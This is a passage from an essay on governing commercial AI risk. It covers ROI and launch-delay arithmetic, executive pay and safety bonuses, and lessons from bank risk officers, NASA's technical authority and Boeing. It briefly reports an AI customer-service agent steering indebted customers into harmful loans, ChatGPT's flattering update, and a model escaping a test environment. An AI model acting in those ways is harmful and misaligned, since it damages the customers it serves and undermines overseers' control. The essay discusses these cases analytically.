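| Audit committee | The list of AI systems and their owners | Three executives shared the agent and none of them owned its advice |

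The technology chief's tests could easily have missed the problem. Suppose 2% of the agent's conversations are with customers who are behind on payments, and it gives harmful advice in a quarter of those, or 0.5% of all conversations. A test of 200 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 37% chance of missing the problem (0.995²⁰⁰). A test of 20 conversations with customers behind on payments would have about a 0.3% chance of missing it (0.75²⁰). The better test needs only a tenth as many conversations, but someone who understands lending would have to suggest it.

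Even a perfect test before the purchase might have found nothing if the agent began to push loans only after the sales chief told staff to aim for more applications. The sales chief therefore made the most serious mistake. The new target changed what the agent did, so the bank should have tested it again, as it would a new product. A council that reviewed only purchases would also have missed the change.

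The lawyers could have asked for access to the agent's conversations, advance notice when the supplier changed the model, and more compensation if it failed. But a good contract mostly determines who pays after a failure. The bank is still answerable to its customers, as Air Canada was in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal ordered it to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

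Maciejko and colleagues recommend that a named executive own each high-impact system. At this bank, that should probably be the head of retail banking, or the sales chief if there isn't one, because that person sets the targets and can see the loans and the complaints. The owner should be accountable for any harm the agent causes as well as for its sales. Risk staff should be able to veto changes to what the agent does, because the owner will benefit from selling more loans.

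The bank also needs to be able to stop the agent quickly. The technology chief's staff control the off switch, but complaints reach the call center first. In PwC's account of AI in customer service, employees step in when an agent is wrong or uncertain, but correcting one conversation at a time would not have protected the other customers here. The bank could let the call center manager pause the agent's loan advice without asking anyone, and require the owner and the risk staff to agree before it resumes. The manager will still hesitate if a pause means thousands of extra calls, so the bank has to keep enough trained people to answer them.

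## Return on investment, executive pay and the cost of safety

The bank's sales chief could show the directors a rising number of loan applications, but no risk officer could have shown them the homes customers kept because of a careful rule. Judging safety by return on investment (ROI), which is net gain divided by cost over a stated period, makes this problem worse. A company knows exactly what it spends on safety, but most of what it gets in return is harm that never happens.

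### How the same controls can lower or raise the return

Suppose a company spends $10 million on an AI project that brings in $14 million. The net gain is $4 million, so the ROI is 40%. The project also has a 5% chance of a failure that would cost $40 million. The safety chief proposes controls that cost $1 million and cut this chance to 1%. Whether the controls improve the ROI depends on which losses the finance chief counts. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

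| Losses counted | ROI without controls | ROI with controls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 3 ÷ 11 = 27% |
| The whole expected loss | (4 − 2) ÷ 10 = 20% | (3 − 0.4) ÷ 11 = 24% |
| Only the company's quarter of the expected loss | (4 − 0.5) ÷ 10 = 35% | (3 − 0.1) ÷ 11 = 26% |

The expected loss, which is the chance of the failure times its cost, is $2 million without the controls and $0.4 million with them. If a budget leaves out this loss, as in the first row, the controls appear only as a cost. In the last row, outsiders bear three quarters of the damage, as a hospital's patients might after a cyberattack, so the controls again look like a bad investment. The product chief and the safety chief could agree on every probability and still make opposite recommendations, because the product chief is calculating the return to the company and the safety chief is including everyone else.

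ROI also penalizes controls more than profit does, because the $1 million both reduces the gain and increases the cost that the gain is divided by. If the company bore 70% of the damage, the controls would raise its expected net gain from $2.6 million to $2.72 million but lower its ROI from 26% to 25%. A finance chief who ranks projects by ROI would reject the controls even though they increase expected profit. Comparing net gains in dollars avoids this mistake but still leaves out the damage that outsiders bear.

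Even if a company counts expected losses when it approves a project, it will usually see no loss afterwards. Without the controls, the project has a 95% chance of avoiding failure and showing an ROI of 40%, whereas with them the reported ROI will almost certainly be 27%. The executive who skipped the controls will therefore usually look like the better manager, and a board that judges executives only by results will promote the wrong one most of the time.

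### When a delay pays

A delay is a control whose main cost is lost sales. It pays when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > M

where p₀ is the probability of harm if the company launches now, p₁ is the probability after the delay, L is the loss and M is the margin forgone. In the earlier example of a three-week delay, the extra tests cut the probability from 2% to 1%, the loss was $1 billion and the margin forgone was $6 million. Dividing M by L gives the smallest fall in probability that is worth waiting for, which is 0.6 percentage points in that case. If the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, the tests would have to cut the probability by 6 points to justify the delay in its own accounts. That is impossible when the whole risk is 2%.

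Executives can easily exaggerate the margin lost to a delayed release. Some customers will buy three weeks later, and the developer's older models stay on sale in the meantime. But when sales are lost, the developer saves very little, because it still has to pay for computers it has rented on multi-year contracts. Some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, as Mills reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

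Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was about $17.0 billion, or roughly $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If a three-week delay lost the company a tenth of its revenue for those weeks and saved it nothing, it would forgo about $390 million in margin. The delay would break even if it cut the probability of a $100 billion harm by 0.39 percentage points. A large company with a great deal to lose from waiting can therefore have good reason to wait for a small reduction in risk, as long as someone counts the full $100 billion of harm.

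### Why the rule fails for catastrophes

If the possible harm is $1 trillion, the same delay is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of that harm by more than about 1 in 2,600. One expert might think the tests lower it by 1 in 1,000, and another by 1 in 10,000. Only the first estimate would justify the delay, and nobody could tell from past launches which estimate is right. A product chief who wants to launch can therefore justify doing so by accepting the second.

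Even a perfect estimate might not persuade a company acting in its own financial interest, because stockholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so they don't count damage beyond the company's value. Insurance normally helps by turning a rare loss into a yearly premium that a finance chief has to budget for. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning in the prospectus that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

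The rule also assumes that gains from many good launches can make up for a bad one. That is reasonable for refunds and outages, but not for a disaster that would destroy the company or kill people who never bought its product.

For dangers like these, boards can set fixed limits, which are conditions under which the company will not release a model, regardless of revenue. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds partly work this way, since a model that crosses one needs further safeguards however well it would sell. With a limit in place, the safety chief has to prove only that the model has crossed it, not that three weeks of tests are worth $390 million.

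Fixed limits are crude. A model just under the limit is allowed even though it is hardly safer than one just over it, and a limit can block a model that would have done far more good than harm. Limits also depend on somebody's judgment of what safety is worth, but people can make that judgment before they know which product it will delay and whose bonus depends on it. The company can still change its mind later, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped most of its promise to pause. It argued that rivals would carry on regardless, which is both a commercial reason and a safety reason, and a company cannot solve that problem by setting limits only for itself.

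A board can combine the two methods, using expected losses for harms that happen often enough to measure, such as wrong refunds, and fixed limits for harms too severe to learn about from experience.

A company must also be able to afford the delays that its safety limits may cause. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The model would show which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and how the delay affects cash, financial forecasts and executives' pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the limit will probably not hold when the directors need it. Sharma also wants consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a delay is to ignore the rule and apologize.

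### What companies know about their returns from AI

Companies that buy AI face a different pressure, because many have promised returns they cannot yet show. For its AI Radar survey, BCG asked nearly 2,400 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives, about their plans for 2026. Half of the chief executives believed their jobs were at risk if AI did not pay off. Companies planned to roughly double the share of revenue they spend on AI, from 0.8% to about 1.7%.

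The survey measured expectations, and BCG sells advice on AI. It found that 62% of chief executives were confident that AI would pay off, compared with 48% of executives outside both the technology department and the top team. BCG suggests that this is because people tend to like a change more when they are close to the decision to make it. It also accepts that chief executives may underestimate the work involved. That would matter because they have the most power to hurry a project.

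The pressure may be less urgent than the fear for jobs suggests, since more than 90% of the companies planned to invest at least as much as before even if AI didn't pay off within a year. Boards have been fairly patient too. John Rodi of the accounting firm KPMG said boards were "not yet fully engaged in the ROI discussion", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026). In a Deloitte survey from about a year earlier, 70% of executives and directors expected to need at least 12 months to solve their problems with returns from generative AI.

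While they wait for profits, companies look for something else to measure. Beena Ammanath of Deloitte suggested adoption rates, productivity gains and reductions in risk. Adoption is by far the easiest to count, and using it as the measure favors whoever wants to launch. The bank's customer service agent would have scored well on adoption even while it steered people into loans they should not have taken.

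Claims about AI's returns are hard to compare because some concern pilots, others productivity and others profit. The best-known figure on pilots comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Challapally, Pease, Raskar and colleagues, who worked with a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They reported that 95% of organizations were getting no measurable return from generative AI. They drew on a few dozen interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects, so the 95% roughly indicates how few companies could document a profit at the time. AI agents have also become far more capable since then.

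There are better measurements of productivity. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used a software company's records to follow about 5,000 customer support agents as they gained access to an AI assistant. On average, the agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced improved the most. This is solid evidence about one kind of job, but it does not show what the company earned, because faster agents raise profit only if the company serves more customers, keeps customers longer or pays fewer agents.

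Evidence on profit is the weakest, since it mostly consists of executives' own reports. In a PwC survey of 4,454 chief executives published in January 2026, 12% said AI had both raised their revenue and lowered their costs, while 56% said it had done neither. These answers describe 2025, and the share reporting both benefits may well be higher now. But they help explain the anxiety in BCG's survey. A chief executive who has to show a profit from AI by the end of the year has little control over how fast customers change their habits, but can quickly cut the testing budget.

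Some companies are instead too cautious about AI. Rama Ramakrishnan, who teaches at MIT's business school, told Bloomberg Government that some people are so apprehensive about AI's errors that they are "literally paralyzed". If the controls in the example above had cost $3 million instead of $1 million, they would have cost more than the $1.6 million of expected damage they prevented, and the sales chief would have been right to object.

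### Whether Anthropic can afford to wait

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its concern for safety may cost them money. Sharma notes that the company says its assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or keep it from general use. But Mills notes that Anthropic also says its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. An investor could therefore use the prospectus to predict either that Anthropic will delay a model or that it won't.

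Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies may simply write this way when they want to sell shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount its stock. Any discount didn't prevent the company from raising a record $81.3 billion in the listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

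The published accounts allow a rough version of Sharma's 90-day test. Rijo reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, running the company for three months cost about $15.5 billion. Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion. Leaving aside new investment in equipment, Anthropic could therefore have covered eight quarters at that cost with no revenue. A delay to one model would not cut off all revenue, because the others would stay on sale.

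So a shortage of cash would be a poor excuse for rushing a launch in the near future, but Anthropic's longer-term finances are less secure. Rijo reports that it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can pay these bills only if it keeps growing quickly. Mills adds that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Anthropic can afford to pause for three months, but it might not be able to afford a policy of always staying a year behind its most reckless rival.

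Investors can also react long before the money runs out, because they can sell their shares even though they cannot outvote the founders. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reasons to put pressure on the company. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

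Anthropic has given up revenue before. In February 2026, according to Nolan, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the prospectus, the continuing dispute may lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. The refusal is better evidence than a promise that Anthropic will accept losses on principle, but refusing two uses to one customer is different from holding back a model that every customer wants while a rival sells something similar. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. She wondered whether competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions would make American developers rethink theirs.

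### Commercial pressure at OpenAI

OpenAI's best-documented conflict between growth and safety involves ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a November 2025 *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries, describes the conflict. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees in a message that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that a new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

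Nobody has shown that the target made the chatbot less safe, and a company can win users by making a product faster or more accurate. But OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update only six months earlier, after learning that people like being flattered. When a team has to raise daily use and reduce flattery, some of the easiest ways to raise use will also increase flattery. The team can measure daily use every morning, but the harm from flattery may take months to detect.

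OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for its own listing in June 2026, but Altman said in September that the company had delayed the listing. OpenAI therefore avoids quarterly scrutiny from public investors for now, though private investors also expect a return. NPR reports that Altman has called the competition between developers a bad thing and a "race dynamic in the fog of war", and that he thinks more caution is warranted. A chief executive can sincerely believe this and still approve a target that adds to the race, because each company benefits from moving faster while everyone shares the danger.

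### What shares and options reward

Executives also have their own money at stake. Dario Amodei received $18 million for 2025, mostly in stock and options, and Daniela Amodei received $16.4 million, according to *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026). The board promised both of them more shares in 2026, some on condition that they stay and some tied to the listing, and neither condition concerns safety.

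Yearly pay gives founders little incentive compared with the shares they already own. NPR reports that each Anthropic co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing. A 1% fall in the share price would cost each of them at least $200 million, about 11 times Dario Amodei's pay for 2025. If the founders give away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, the same fall would still cost each of them at least $40 million. A board would therefore need to offer a very large safety bonus to influence a founder's decisions.

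Employees who test models for safety also own shares. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, or about $44 million each on average, although the shares are surely held very unevenly. If a tester's warning led to a delay and the share price fell by 5%, the average holding would lose about $2.2 million on paper. People who joined for the mission may not care about that loss. Owning shares also gives staff a reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company, but that disaster might never happen, while the loss from a delay would appear the same day.

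Stock options encourage risk more strongly than shares do. An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and it is worthless if the share price stays below that. Suppose the fixed price is $100. A cautious plan would take the share price to $105, while a hasty launch would take it to $140 or $60 with equal chances. A shareholder should prefer the cautious plan, because the share would be worth only $100 on average after a hasty launch. But an option holder should prefer the hasty launch, because it yields either $40 or nothing, an average of $20, while the cautious plan yields $5.

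*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) tests whether paying chief executives in stock options affects product safety. It examines recalls at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees products such as medicines and medical devices. Companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options tended to have more recalls. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving chief executives, perhaps because their reputation and identity depended more on the company.

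The study is the most relevant evidence on executive pay and product safety, but it cannot prove that options cause recalls. Boards may give options to executives in businesses that are already risky, or hire bold people who ask for them. Recalls are also an imperfect sign of danger, since a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. AI developers have no close equivalent of a recall, so researchers cannot repeat the study with them. The result about founders is mildly reassuring for Anthropic and Meta, but it applies less to a recently hired executive with a large grant of options and a launch to deliver.

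An ordinary profit bonus is one-sided in the same way. Suppose the executive who runs the $10 million project gets 5% of its reported profit. Without the controls, the executive has a 95% chance of receiving $200,000, or $190,000 on average. With them, the executive has a 99% chance of receiving $150,000, or $148,500 on average. The executive does better without the controls even if the company pays for all the damage, because a bonus cannot fall below zero. The company could fix this by subtracting the expected loss from the profit before calculating the bonus, which would then be $100,000 without the controls and $130,000 with them. Someone other than the executive would have to estimate the probabilities.

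### Bonuses for safety and security

A few large companies have tied part of executives' pay to safety or security. Microsoft did so in 2024, a year after Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email through its cloud service. Since its 2025 fiscal year, cybersecurity work has determined a third of the individual-performance portion of top executives' annual bonuses. Satya Nadella also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for 2024, and the board cut it by about half, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose to about $79 million, because most of it came in stock. The cut was public and probably got colleagues' attention, but it was a small financial incentive.

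Boeing changed bonuses further down the ranks. In March 2024, two months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, the company made safety and quality count for 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial airplane division. Financial results had previously counted for 75%. The new formula applies to the managers who decide whether an unfinished job can move along the production line, and they are more likely than a billionaire founder to care about a change in their bonus. Neither Microsoft nor Boeing kept a comparable group of staff on the old terms, so outsiders have no good way to tell what effect the new bonuses had.

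The main objection to such bonuses is that people may earn them by reporting less. Suppose a company has ten dangerous incidents every year, and staff report eight of them in the first year. In the second year, when each report reduces their manager's bonus, they report four. The company rewards the manager for halving the number of incidents, when only the number of reports has halved, and the directors know less about what happened. At an AI developer, a manager could get much the same result without hiding anything, by classifying a model's escape from a test environment as a minor technical fault.

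It is plausible that bonuses lead people to under-report safety problems, but there is little evidence that they do. In *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office found only two studies that had tested whether safety incentives affected workers' reports of injuries, and neither found a link. Several experts nevertheless told the office that rewarding low injury rates might discourage reporting. Under-reporting could be more common in AI than in a factory because misbehaving models are harder to count than injured workers.

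A bonus plan can also fail when all its figures are accurate. The drilling company Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, which exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven people. Transocean still described 2010 as its best year for safety by the measures in its bonus plan, and paid its executives bonuses on that basis. They gave the money to charity after a public outcry. The plan measured how often accidents happened and how severe they might have been across the whole fleet, so the company could score well despite one terrible accident. A developer that paid executives for reducing the share of harmful answers from a chatbot could make the same mistake, because that share is a poor measure of whether a model might help someone build a weapon.

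A better bonus would reward executives for finding problems. The board could pay them for finishing the planned tests, fixing known flaws quickly and passing on warnings, and cancel several years' bonuses for any executive who conceals an incident. Staff could game this too, by filing dozens of trivial reports. Microsoft relies partly on directors' judgment of each executive's work, which is harder to game than a count but easier to inflate out of politeness. Internal auditors could check either kind of score against the anonymous reports that California's SB 53 requires companies to share with directors. If staff keep warning about dangers that the executive's score doesn't reflect, the directors should trust the staff first and ask the executive to explain.

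### People with nothing to gain from a launch

Anthropic removes the financial incentive for its trustees. The trust has no financial stake in the company, so if a delay cut Anthropic's value by $50 billion, the trustees would lose nothing through the trust. They would also lose nothing by demanding a pointless delay, so the company has to rely on their judgment, rather than their financial interest, to avoid one.

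The trustees do not make release decisions, and the people who do are less insulated. One of the directors the trust elects also needs approval from the board's nominating committee, which the Associated Press expected the founders to control. Listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares. If Anthropic does the same for the directors the trust elects, they will have some of the financial interest that the trustees lack. Fixed cash fees would keep them closer to the trustees' position.

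A company could pay its safety chief in cash as well, on a contract that runs for several years whether or not the models ship on time. The safety chief could then recommend a delay without losing money. The job would be hard to fill, however, when engineers at the same company hold shares worth tens of millions of dollars. The company could offer a larger salary, or let new safety staff exchange their shares for a fund that owns the whole stock market. The fund would also give them a small financial reason to care about damage to other businesses.

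## What other hazardous industries show about separating safety from commerce

A safety chief on a fixed salary would have no financial stake in a launch, but AI developers have made too few launches for anyone to measure whether this prevents harm. If a new arrangement halved the chance of a disaster from 2% per launch to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 launches under the new arrangement and 2,300 under the old one to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Five developers that each released six major models a year would take about 150 years to make that many launches.

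Banks, space agencies, aircraft makers and hospitals have been trying to separate safety from commerce for much longer than AI companies have, and some keep records good enough to study.

### Risk officers in banks

Before the financial crisis, bank traders had much the same incentives as a product chief with a launch date. A risky trade could raise this year's bonus, while the loss might come years later and fall on somebody else. Banks employed risk officers to restrain the traders. The crisis hurt some banks far more than others, so economists could study whether the risk officers had made a difference.

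*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored risk management at 72 of the 100 largest American bank holding companies for each year from 1994 to 2009. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, and higher still if that person was an executive officer, was among the five best-paid executives and earned a large fraction of the chief executive's pay. Its score also rose if its board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with experience in finance.

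The measure of danger was the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, the fall in the following year was 5% to 13% smaller, enough to reduce the average from 4.7% to roughly 4.1–4.4%. Banks with high scores just before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better profits in 2007 and 2008.

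A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so the officer could get credit for the bank's caution. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself in other years. In a second test, they predicted a bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The link held in both tests, but they accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate. Some of their evidence favors the bank's caution as the explanation, because the banks that did worst in 1998 did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards.

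Banks with high scores held fewer of the private mortgage securities at the center of the crisis, which was the most direct evidence that risk officers had kept their banks out of trouble. But this difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for the banks' size.

Appointing a chief risk officer did little by itself. The share of the banks with such an officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, when the crisis was at its worst. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, the combined score predicted risk, but neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the board's oversight did so separately. An AI developer that appoints a head of safety and changes nothing else should probably expect little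 from the appointment.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

The best-known evidence that a risk officer should report to the board comes from 13 banks in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012). The study started with 372 American banks but had reporting lines for only 85, mostly the larger ones. The risk officer reported to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 either had no risk officer or had one who reported to somebody else.

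Between July 2007 and December 2008, the 85 banks lost an average of about 26% of their stock market value. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, Aebi and colleagues estimated that returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the officer reported to the board, and about 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Profits followed the same pattern.

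A gap of some 50 points is implausibly large for the effect of a reporting line. With groups of six and seven, one or two banks that did unusually well or badly could account for much of it. Aebi and colleagues also could not reliably check whether some other feature of these banks explained both the reporting line and the returns. The result supports giving a safety chief a direct line to the directors, but anyone who cites it should mention that it comes from 13 banks.

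The other results are less favorable to boards. Simply having a risk committee did not help. In the smaller sample, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting it held per year with returns about 5 points higher. A committee would therefore have had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower returns, but the average committee met about four times.

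Banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis, and did worse in some tests. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to earn more for stockholders before the crisis, which encouraged risks that later went wrong. Directors who are independent of the executives still answer to the owners, so at an AI developer whose owners want a fast release, a more independent board could add to the pressure on the safety staff.

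The companies that signed the White House accord promised to have board committees, and the government has already tried something similar with banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required American banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks which created a committee because of the law did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily were less risky, especially when the committee's members knew a lot about risk. This could mean that a committee works only if the board wants it, or just that careful banks tend to set up committees.

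For an earlier version of the research, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 committee chairs. They concluded that the committees actively monitored management instead of approving whatever it proposed, but that tasks required by regulators left less room for monitoring. Committee chairs are not neutral judges of their own committees, and one of the researchers chairs a bank's board. Still, the complaint about required tasks is a useful warning for AI developers, whose new committees could easily spend their meetings checking that the company has filed its reports.

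A bank can have a full set of risk controls and still make a terrible bet. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out that JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on trades run from London.

### Britain's named executives

After the financial crisis, British lawmakers were more concerned with holding individuals responsible than with reporting lines. "A buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere," a parliamentary commission wrote in 2013. It concluded that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

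Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, each senior manager at a bank needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If something goes wrong in one of those areas, regulators can fine a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank also keeps a map of everyone's responsibilities, which should show any area that nobody is responsible for. The bank itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs.

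The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, reviewed the rules after four years in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In its survey, 94% of the senior managers who responded and 96% of the firms thought the rules had improved behavior. As the PRA acknowledged, respondents had a reason to praise the rules because their regulator was asking. Mondaq describes a survey by the banks' trade association in which 60 senior managers reported more caution about risk, but there was less evidence of a change among other staff.

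The PRA cites better evidence from an independent survey of bank employees. The share who believed that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The survey had no comparison group, so something else may have caused the rise. None of these surveys measured whether banks lost less money or harmed fewer customers.

Regulators have punished few people. In about four and a half years, banks notified the PRA of disciplinary action against senior managers only 16 times, out of about 7,850 senior roles. Over roughly the same period, the Financial Conduct Authority, which also regulates banks, opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The figures could be this low because the rules deterred misconduct or because nobody was enforcing them. Hickman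 (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, takes the less favourable view that the regime is sound in principle but falls short in practice.

A later case resembles a disputed AI launch. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for days or weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its main supplier properly. Abarca had relied too heavily on the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

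The fine gives technical leaders a strong reason to ask suppliers for evidence. But TSB's board had approved the move, and no other executive at the bank is known to have been fined over it. If a company names only its technical leader as responsible for a system, commercial leaders who want it by a set date may have less to fear. The European Commission's code for AI developers avoids part of this problem because the head of product is also expected to own risks.

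On October 22, 2026, British regulators proposed shrinking the scheme by ending certification for about 139,000 people, which could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Certification covers staff below the senior managers, so the senior managers would keep their named duties. The government's stated aim, in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), is to reduce the burden without undermining high standards.

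### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, published its report that August and blamed NASA's organization and culture as much as the foam.

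While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. NASA normally required proof that a flight was safe, but in this case the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, which they could not do without the pictures. The manager who led the mission's decision-making team was also helping to prepare a later launch, which a serious foam problem could have delayed. NASA was under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

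The investigators traced this partly to how NASA divided authority. The shuttle program's managers were responsible for its schedule, cost and safety, and could waive its technical requirements. Many of the safety staff depended on the program for funding. The investigators therefore recommended an independent technical authority, which would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide on every waiver, and decide what counted as an abnormal event. NASA headquarters would pay for it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

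The US Navy began its submarine safety program after the Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. A submarine program's manager controls the money and the schedule, but can choose only among options that a separate technical authority has found acceptable. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since then, the Scorpion, which had not been certified under the program. The Navy also improved its designs, materials and inspections, so the division of authority accounts for only part of the improvement in safety.

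NASA first gave selected engineers authority over particular systems, then settled on three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and crew health. Their funding doesn't come from the programs they check. Before NASA accepts a risk to people, the technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable, the people who will bear it must consent, and the program manager must formally accept it. Someone who disagrees can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

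In June 2006, Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the chief safety officer, used this right to object when they recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off its tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them, partly because he argued that a delay would increase schedule pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor chose not to appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery landed safely.

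Griffin could overrule NASA's technical authority, but it ensured that he knew about the objections, had to answer them, and would have been personally accountable for a disaster. A chief executive who recorded the safety chief's advice before each AI launch would be in a similar position. However, the astronauts on Discovery had agreed to take the risk, while people outside an AI company have no comparable chance to refuse.

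The shuttle's safety record after Columbia is weak evidence that the reforms worked. It flew 22 more times without another loss, but NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely anyway. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit. The case for a separate technical authority rests much more on how the Columbia decision went wrong than on the flights that followed.

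### Boeing's reorganization and the door plug

By the end of 2019, Boeing had most of the structure that reformers want AI developers to adopt. After the two 737 MAX crashes, over which stockholders later sued its directors, the board created an Aerospace Safety Committee. Many engineers had reported to managers in charge of selling or building particular airplanes. Boeing moved them under its chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. The head of a new safety organization reported to both the chief engineer and the board committee.

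On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel, known as a door plug, so that others could repair rivets, and had closed it without reinstalling four bolts. They didn't record opening it, so no inspector knew to check it. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight in the factory, and criticized the Federal Aviation Administration for failing to make the company fix a known problem with its records.

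An expert panel that Congress had ordered after the crashes was already studying Boeing's safety culture. It began work in 2023 and reported in February 2024, after conducting more than 250 interviews and reviewing over 4,000 pages of company documents. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Many employees did not understand the company's systems for reporting concerns, or know which one to use. Boeing had also reorganized the staff who check its designs on the FAA's behalf, which made it harder for managers to punish them for raising problems. But the panel thought managers could still retaliate, for example through decisions about pay and furloughs.

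Boeing seems not to have completed the reform for its engineers. It had changed its organization chart, but some managers with other priorities could still affect the careers of people who were supposed to be independent. An AI developer could do the same by moving its testers out of the research department while still letting research managers rank them for bonuses.

Boeing had responded to a design failure by reforming how it managed design, but the next serious failure, the door plug, came in production. A new reporting line for engineers could not make a factory worker record that someone had opened a panel. AI developers could repeat Boeing's mistake by overseeing the release decision closely while paying less attention to what their models do during testing.

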